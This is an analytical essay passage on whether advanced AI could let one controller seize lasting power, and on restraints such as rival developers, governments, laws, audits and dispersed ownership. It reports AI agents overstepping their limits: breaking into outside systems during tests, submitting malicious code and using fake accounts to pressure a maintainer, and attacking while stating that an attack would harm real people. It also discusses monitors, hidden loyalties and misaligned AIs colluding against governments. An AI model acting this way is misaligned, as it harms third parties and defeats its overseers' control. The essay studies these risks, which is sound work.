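This problem is worse for opinions than for physical facts. A ruler can now estimate a harvest from satellite images without relying on officials. Frightened people hide their opinions, so AI would have to infer them from purchases, movements and private conversations, and it might often be wrong. But rulers want to know what people think mainly because discontented people might overthrow them, so a ruler whom no revolt could threaten would have much less need to know.

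### Trusting work that nobody can check

A controller who sees one piece of work in 14,000 has to trust the rest. Random checks can take a long time to find a rare breach. Suppose the founder of Brackwater checks 100 items a day, and one item in 10,000 seriously breaks the founder's instructions. There would be 1,000 breaches a day, but each day's checks would have only about a 1% chance of finding one. On average, the founder would take 100 days to find the first breach, and by then there would have been 100,000.

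Anthropic had to search for rare failures in 2026, after its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 records of its models' work and found three incidents. That search missed a set of records that contained a fourth. The company then scanned 481 million records. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, and Anthropic's own AI, Claude, reviewed those, a task that would have taken one person 35 years at a record a minute for twelve hours a day.

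The wider search found no other incident as serious, which is reassuring if Claude is a reliable reviewer. At this scale, having AI check AI may be the only option. A controller can make the checks more independent by using models from different developers, or an older model that has proved trustworthy. But an older model may not understand what a much more capable one is doing.

Another incident shows why reading a model's explanations isn't enough. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to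 pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). Nobody came to harm. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's safeguards for its public models were switched off, so the incident is weak evidence of how often ordinary users would see such behaviour.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the exercise in simulation. In its written reasoning, the model often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. A controller might therefore ask such a system whether a plan is acceptable, be correctly told that it isn't, and still see the system carry it out.

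Anthropic regularly assesses the danger from its own models. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are very unlikely to have severe hidden aims that affect everything they do, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from lesser failures. The report also concedes that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal website, notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low".

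In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of training and safeguards. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

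Someone who plans to rule through superhuman AI can't rely on the AI being too weak to escape their control, because the plan works only if the AI is capable enough to overpower everyone else. Better tests might offer some reassurance, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on alignment tests because its training taught it to pass them.

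This uncertainty gives a cautious controller a strong reason to wait, but it does less to deter someone who is reckless or expects a rival to move first. If such a person hands an army to AI and then loses control of the AI, everyone else may be in at least as much danger as under a human dictator.

### Even a loyal adviser steers

Suppose researchers solve this problem, and the founder's AI reliably tries to do what the founder wants. The AI would still influence what the founder wants, because people's choices often depend on how a question is phrased.

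Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981) that describing the same options differently can change which one people choose. They asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the certain result was described as 200 people living, 72% chose it. When it was described as 400 people dying, 22% did.

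An adviser has to choose how to word the questions it asks the founder. A superhuman adviser could often predict the founder's answer to each version of a question, so by choosing the wording it would in effect choose the answer. Even if it showed the founder two versions, it would still have to decide which came first and what else to mention.

The AI could try to avoid this by following orders literally. But an order to end a city's traffic jams leaves thousands of choices open, and some ways of obeying it, such as evicting half the residents, would horrify the person who gave it. Asking about every choice would take far more time than the founder has.

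The AI could instead do whatever it predicted the founder would approve of. But an AI trained to win approval might learn to make approval easier to get, such as by encouraging the founder to want things that are easy to provide. To prevent that, its designers would have to make it protect the founder's judgment and act on what the founder would want after learning more and thinking for longer. That goal is much more demanding than obedience, and it may not even have a clear meaning if the founder's conclusions would depend on which books or arguments the founder encountered first.

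Human advisers also steer the people they advise without making them powerless. Cardinal Richelieu shaped much of French policy under Louis XIII, but the king could have dismissed him. A controller who can reject a proposal, see the rejection take effect and replace the adviser still has real power. The steering argument is also weaker for rulers with simple, fixed aims. A ruler who wants to stay in power and punish enemies leaves an adviser much less to interpret than one who wants the country to flourish.

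### Old age, death and quarrels

Naming an heir gives that person something to gain from the ruler's early death, but naming nobody risks a fight over the succession. Gordon Tullock discussed this problem in *Autocracy* (1987). European monarchies reduced it by letting the eldest son inherit automatically, since he was usually young enough to wait for the throne. In *Delivering Stability* (2014), Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell studied 961 monarchs who ruled between 1000 and 1800 and found that those with this rule were less likely to lose their thrones.

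Dictatorships usually outlive their dictators. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz examined 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. Death has been a better check on a ruler's policies than on the regime itself. Within a few years of Mao Zedong's death in 1976, the same Communist Party was dismantling much of his economic system.

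AI might help researchers slow ageing and so extend a ruler's life, though nobody knows by how much, and it could keep enforcing the ruler's wishes after the ruler dies. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could preserve an institution's goals for millions of years, because digital systems can copy information and correct errors.

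For example, machines could keep eleven copies of a ruler's instructions, compare them every year, and use the majority version to repair any damaged copy. If each copy has a separate 1% chance of damage in a year, the chance that most of them fail in the same year is less than one in two billion. This figure doesn't apply if a rival can attack all eleven at once.

Preserving the words of an instruction doesn't settle what they mean. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution has promised "equal protection of the laws" since 1868. The Supreme Court ruled in 1896 that this promise allowed racial segregation, and in 1954 that it prohibited segregation in public schools. A stored copy of the AI the ruler originally instructed could help later systems interpret the instructions consistently, but it might have no good answer to a situation the ruler never imagined.

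Dictators have had more to fear from their colleagues than from the public. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, 205 of whom were removed by insiders.

But quarrels need not continue until one person is left. Suppose five equal partners control an AI system, and any majority can expel the others. Each partner wants a larger share of power but wants even more to stay in the group. Four can safely expel the fifth. The four would then stop, because if three of them expelled the fourth, two of those three could expel the third, and none of them could be sure of being in the final pair. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analysed contests like this in *Coalition Formation in Nondemocracies* (2008). Their reasoning suggests that a small group could hold together even if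 its members didn't trust one another.

Superhuman AI might upset that balance, because the first partner to gain sole command of it could permanently exclude the others. The partners could try to prevent this by using machines that obey only orders they have all approved. But they would have to trust whoever built the machines, and one stubborn partner could block every decision.

### Which limits would aligned AI remove?

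If AI reliably did what its controller intended, the AI workforce would not turn on its controller. The controller would still have only 720 minutes in a working day, but AI supervisors would pass on the matters the controller most wanted to see. Advisers would report bad news truthfully if the controller wanted the truth, though a controller who wanted flattery could still get it.

Hayek's problem would not disappear in the same way, because it depends on how much AI can find out and process. Steering would continue, but it would be less dangerous if the AI protected the controller's judgment. Quarrels among partners might get worse, because an obedient superhuman workforce is more valuable than one that might rebel.

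Solving alignment would therefore remove one of the strongest practical reasons for a would-be ruler to hesitate. Leaving it unsolved would also be dangerous, since people could then lose power to the AI itself. But making AI trustworthy to its controller would not protect everyone else from a controller who misuses it.

### Governing well is harder than doing harm

Most of these limits make it hard to govern well, but they offer much less protection against a ruler willing to govern badly. Mao's government misjudged the harvest catastrophically, yet Mao led the party until he died. A famine in North Korea in the 1990s killed at least hundreds of thousands of people, yet Kim Jong Il ruled until 2011 and left power to his son.

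Repression can also work with very poor information. In July 1937 Stalin's secret police issued an order that gave each Soviet region quotas of people to shoot or send to camps, more than 250,000 in all. Officials could fill these quotas without establishing who was an enemy.

Mass surveillance could be just as indiscriminate. Suppose 1,000 people in a country of 20 million are plotting against the ruler, and an AI system detects 90% of plotters but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 plotters and about 200,000 innocent people. A fair court would find this evidence nearly worthless, since fewer than one in 200 of those flagged are guilty, but a ruler with enough prisons could lock up everyone flagged, including most of the plotters.

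Until now, a ruler who imprisons people has needed willing guards and has lost the prisoners' work and taxes. Misgovernment could also leave a country too poor to keep up with its rivals. Full automation would weaken all these limits.

Neglecting people takes even less knowledge. A controller who wants to cover farmland with solar panels needs to know which land is sunny, but nothing about the people who live there.

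## What else could restrain a controller?

If a controller needs no customers and doesn't mind governing badly, somebody else has to stop them. Rival developers, the controller's own government, other states, courts and voters might each be able to, but only under certain conditions.

### Rival developers

A rival gives customers another supplier and a government another AI with which to defend itself. Cotra compares this to police needing cars to catch criminals who drive. But a rival is useful in this way only if its AI is nearly as good as the controller's.

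For now, several rivals meet that standard. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses ratings from Arena, where people vote for the better of two AI answers. In March, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another on a chess-style rating scale, so voters would be expected to prefer the top model to the fourth only about 53% of the time. Leads have also become shorter. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped an index of AI capabilities for about a year after its release in March 2023, while the next-longest lead lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

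Models that anyone can download are not far behind the best closed models. Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months in early 2026, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3. These figures may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret. The secret tests are probably more reliable, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident.

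These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can use, so they would miss a company that had pulled far ahead in private. Even a short lead could grow quickly if AI progress sped up. Rivals might also merge or cooperate. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to create a joint standards body. Shared standards could make AI safer, but the companies that write them could also use them to keep newcomers out.

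Rivalry restrains a controller only if each side's AI obeys that side. Cotra warns that if the American and Chinese militaries both relied on badly misaligned AI, the two systems might cooperate to overthrow both governments, even if the systems' goals differed.

### The developer's own government

AI companies need land, electricity and staff, and a government can cut off all three. It can also tax a company, arrest its executives or seize its data centres. But to do so in time, officials must know what the company is doing, be willing to act, and not depend on the company's AI to enforce their decision.

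Officials may know very little. Görgen describes how OpenAI's agents got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission in mid-2026. OpenAI didn't notice the intrusions, which were discovered by Transluce, an independent lab. In August OpenAI learned that another of its agents had broken into the website of Australia's public health system, but it didn't tell the Australian government until September 10, through a public mailbox. Nobody was trying to seize power in these cases, and someone who was would take more care to avoid detection.

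Governments may also prefer not to act. In September Donald Trump promised never to "stifle the growth of a technology that will be bigger than the industrial revolution" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). But three months earlier his government had ordered Anthropic to restrict its best models, so a government that is friendly to the industry can still act firmly against one company.

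A government strong enough to control the AI companies might use them to make itself unaccountable. Linch, a reader of Cotra's essay, thinks partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state. The president's staff might then decide which goals the leading AI systems have. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials. That would be a bad trade if nonplus is right that company-led routes make up only about a third of the risk.

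Courts can limit what a government seizes. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so, and he returned them. Truman complied partly because he needed Congress, his officials and the steelworkers, and a president with an obedient superhuman workforce would have fewer reasons to comply.

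### Other states

Foreign governments can refuse to sell what a controller needs. In April 2025 China restricted exports of several rare earth metals in response to American tariffs, and within weeks Ford had to halt production at a Chicago factory for lack of rare earth magnets. After China announced much broader controls that October, the two countries agreed a truce in which China suspended the new controls for a year and the United States lowered some tariffs. A supplier with a near-monopoly can therefore get concessions even from the world's largest economy.

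The Netherlands could similarly embargo chipmaking machines, since the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced kind. But an embargo would mainly limit a controller's expansion. Chips already in data centres would keep working for years, and superhuman AI might find substitutes in that time.

States can also threaten force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any country close to dominating the world through AI should expect rivals to sabotage its projects, first by cyberattack and if necessary by bombing data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Satellites can detect a missile launch within minutes, but a sudden improvement in a model may leave no visible sign. A state could therefore strike too late, or start a war over progress that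 hadn't happened.

Agreements would be less dangerous than sabotage, but whoever is ahead has the least reason to sign one. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump did not want to go much further "because we're leading", as Rugaber and colleagues quote him. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. A country that might lose its lead within months has more reason to bargain than one that expects to keep it.

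Most countries have no leading models and supply nothing to the AI industry that they could withhold. Görgen points out that they were absent from the meetings where companies and the US government decided who would oversee AI.

### Laws and voters

The European Union's AI Act is the strongest law now in force that deals specifically with advanced AI. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of the most advanced models, evaluate those models, require companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn, though it prefers to begin with technical discussions. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

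The first test began within weeks, when the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details after their AI agents escaped test environments over the summer and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission may open formal investigations in December or January. But the Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises. If those experts are right, a company could avoid the law by keeping its most dangerous model in the laboratory.

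The penalties also work best against companies that want to sell things. A fine of 3% of OpenAI's current revenue would be about $1.5 billion, which is small compared with the value of dominating the world economy. Losing access to 450 million Europeans would hurt much more, but only while the company needs customers.

American policy depends more on promises. On September 29, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised to adopt internal controls, hire an outside auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the results. Görgen says they also agreed to designate a team to prevent unintended intrusions. Rugaber and colleagues note that companies were already taking some of these steps, and that the text allows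 for making them law later.

That arrangement might catch careless engineers, but it would do little to restrain the person in charge. Görgen objects that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can punish anyone for ignoring them. Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, holds a majority of its shareholder votes, so he can in effect choose the directors who would read the reports about the company.

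Five weeks later, American voters gave the Democrats both houses of Congress, with at least 54 senators and about 255 representatives (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). From January they can investigate the administration and AI companies, bargain over spending and block the president's nominees (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). But if every member voted, they would need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override a presidential veto.

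The AI industry's political spending achieved little in the 2026 US midterms. Most Republicans backed by the industry's super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums, lost their races (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). *Big money flops as Democrats sweep US Congress* (AFP, 2026) describes the result as a defeat for Elon Musk too. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centres helped some Democrats win. But Republicans did badly almost everywhere, so many of the industry's candidates would probably have lost whoever funded them. Wealthy donors may have more success in quieter years, or by lobbying the winners.

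Elections are also slow. If AI produced a century of technological progress in a decade, each two-year term of the House of Representatives would contain twenty years of progress. Voters could punish a party that let one group take control, but by the next election that group might be able to ignore the result.

### Making companies sell the AI they use

Cotra proposes requiring AI companies to sell any model they use internally. Rivals, auditors and government agencies could then defend themselves with the same AI the leading company has. A company also couldn't spend months using a secret model to build a better one while everyone else fell further behind.

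The most serious objection is that selling a dangerous model lets more people do harm with it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment in which GLM 5.3, a freely downloadable model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six versions of it. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. A stronger model might help people make biological weapons, and no software update would protect against those.

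80,000 Hours suggests as a compromise that companies share capabilities widely when that is safe, and otherwise only with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors. Somebody would still have to decide what is safe, and a company that wanted to keep its advantage could exaggerate the danger. Cotra's version avoids that problem because a company that judged a model too dangerous to sell would have to stop using it too. But this might prevent the company from studying the model to make it safer.

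Equal access to a model wouldn't mean equal power. If the developer has enough chips to run ten million copies and a government agency can afford 10,000, the developer has a thousand times as much AI labour. A rule requiring equal access would have to cover computing power as well, or at least prevent the developer from charging prices nobody else could pay.

### Training AI to obey the law

Cotra also wants companies to train AI to obey the law rather than the company, and to have internal controls that stop a chief executive from secretly retraining it. If a general ordered such a system to arrest the legislature, it would refuse. Human soldiers have sometimes refused such orders. Replacing them with AI could remove that restraint, and the proposal would try to preserve it.

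But a ruler can change the law. In March 1933, with the Communist members under arrest or in hiding, the German parliament passed an act that let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. An AI that just followed the latest statute would have served the dictatorship. Designers could instead tell it to protect elections and the separation of powers, but they would then be deciding which laws it could disregard. A company might also become dominant without breaking any law, by outgrowing its rivals.

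The proposal also assumes that training works. If developers can't reliably make AI obey its owner, they probably can't make it obey the law either.

### Looking for secret loyalties

Davidson and colleagues want audits because a model trained to obey the law in public might still secretly serve somebody else. Auditors could examine a model's training data and inner workings and test whether particular names or phrases change its behaviour. Tight security would also make it harder for an insider to alter a model after the audit.

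Davidson and colleagues also advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Suppose an army buys a quarter of its drones from each of four companies, and one company has secretly made its drones loyal to its chief executive. The army would still have the other three-quarters to resist a coup. But if all four companies built their systems on the same downloaded model, a loyalty hidden in that model could affect the whole fleet.

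An audit can't prove that a model has no hidden loyalty, and the person most able to hide one may have better AI than the auditors. Audits are therefore most useful early, before any company has a large lead. They also require companies to give outsiders access to their most valuable secrets, which creates new opportunities for theft.

### Giving legislatures and courts their own AI

A legislature can't supervise a government if it can't follow the government's reasoning. If Congress and the courts had AI as capable as the president's, they could check a claim that blocking a merger would ruin the economy, or find the one important clause in a 5,000-page contract. 80,000 Hours also suggests writing contracts between AI companies and the government so that no single person or agency gets too much influence.

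Congress has given up expert help before. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science, and stopped funding the office in 1995. A legislature run by the president's allies might not want an independent check. A court still needs somebody to carry out its rulings, even if it has an excellent AI adviser. Legislators' AI could also be biased if it came from the company they were investigating.

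### Spreading ownership

A public fund could spread ownership of AI, though its managers might become too powerful. 80,000 Hours proposes spreading physical control as well, by building data centres in democracies outside the United States. A host government could switch off the machines on its territory if their owner tried to seize power.

A host country could also threaten to switch off the chips on its soil for selfish reasons, or seize them. More sites would give thieves more places from which to steal a dangerous model. A controller who kept enough chips at home might not need the ones abroad.

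### Collective bargaining over information

AI companies train their models on articles, research, artwork and code that other people have made. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that the central problem is that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Most of its value then goes to whoever has the capital to exploit it. In the extreme, a single owner could end up with the money, information and market power, which they call a "capital singularity".

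One proposed remedy is for journalists, scientists, artists and others to pool their information and negotiate together. Suppose 1,000 publishers each have an archive. An AI company would lose little without any one of them, so it might pay each $1,000. If losing all of them would cost the company $100 million, together they could ask for up to $100,000 each. They could also demand limits on how the company uses its models, or regular reports about those models.

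Publishers who negotiate a price together may break antitrust law, so Vincent and colleagues want regulators to explicitly permit such groups. They concede that a very powerful group could become a "labor cartel" that harms the market. But they doubt that regulation alone would work, because AI companies have political influence and no regulator covers the whole world. Freely available models wouldn't be enough either if only rich companies could afford to use them on a large scale.

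Secrecy would also help auditors, who Vincent and colleagues point out need information that a model has never seen to test it properly. The gap between open and closed models is larger on secret tests, which suggests that it matters whether a model has seen the test material.

The plan's leverage would probably fade as AI improved. Companies already have copies of much of what people have published, and they increasingly train models on problems with checkable answers. Superhuman AI could run its own experiments and write its own textbooks, which would put people who sell information in the same position as people who sell labour.

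### Could some concentration make AI safer?

Most of these proposals assume that spreading power is good, but 80,000 Hours describes how concentration could reduce some other dangers. A developer without competitors would have less reason to neglect safety. If only one organisation had the most dangerous capabilities, terrorists would find them harder to obtain. And a single dominant country would have no equal to fight a great war against.

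Events in 2026 partly support the argument about racing. Görgen cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees warned managers about inadequate monitoring months before the company's agents hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The employees were told that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. But in September, OpenAI halted the release of another model over safety concerns despite the competition.

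Part of the argument about misuse is that a leak becomes more likely as the number of developers grows. If each developer has an independent 2% chance per year of letting a dangerous model leak, the chance of at least one leak in a given year is 2% with one developer and about 18% with ten. However, if there is only one developer and its controller misuses the model, nobody else has comparable AI to respond with.

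Cotra accepts that there is a conflict, since keeping several companies level with one another leaves each with less time to make its AI safe. 80,000 Hours replies that regulation and international agreements could also reduce racing and misuse, and that audits help against both disobedient AI and secret loyalties. It adds that the period before a monopoly could be especially dangerous, because companies and countries that expected the winner to take everything would take greater risks to avoid losing, and might attack first.

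Having a small number of closely supervised AI developers might limit leaks without giving anyone complete control. Similarly, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although many more could build them, and those nine still check one another. Such an arrangement would be harder to achieve for AI, because copying a model is much easier than enriching uranium.

80,000 Hours also considers whether a completely secure ruler might be less brutal, because they would not need to silence critics to stay in power. But such a ruler could still be cruel out of spite or ideology, and nobody could intervene.

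### Will power stay dispersed anyway?

Extreme concentration may never become a serious possibility. AI might prove worse at persuasion or research than many people expect, or research might become harder as fast as AI improves. If commercial competition continued, customers would keep getting better models, and AI could help citizens understand policy and express their views to governments. People who have power now would also fight to keep it.

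The evidence from the past three years mostly fits this view. AI developers' leads over their rivals have been short, downloadable models have stayed within months of the best models, Europe has given its regulators real powers, and American voters have punished candidates backed by the AI industry. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task by 2047, but put the full automation of all occupations at 2116. Even a few decades would give governments many chances to correct mistakes. However, the survey dates from 2023, and AI has since advanced much faster than many researchers expected.

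This evidence supports the default view most strongly if AI progress remains gradual. If progress is rapid, rivals could fall behind, regulators could fail to keep up and elections could come too late. Having several restraints would then offer less protection than it seems to, because the same cause could weaken them all.

Dispersal also depends on people continuing to defend it, and they can react to a widening gap between companies only if they know about it. 80,000 Hours suggests requiring companies to disclose what their AI can do and how they use it, and protecting employees who report wrongdoing. Disclosure might help competitors copy dangerous advances, so regulators may have to see some of the information before the public does.
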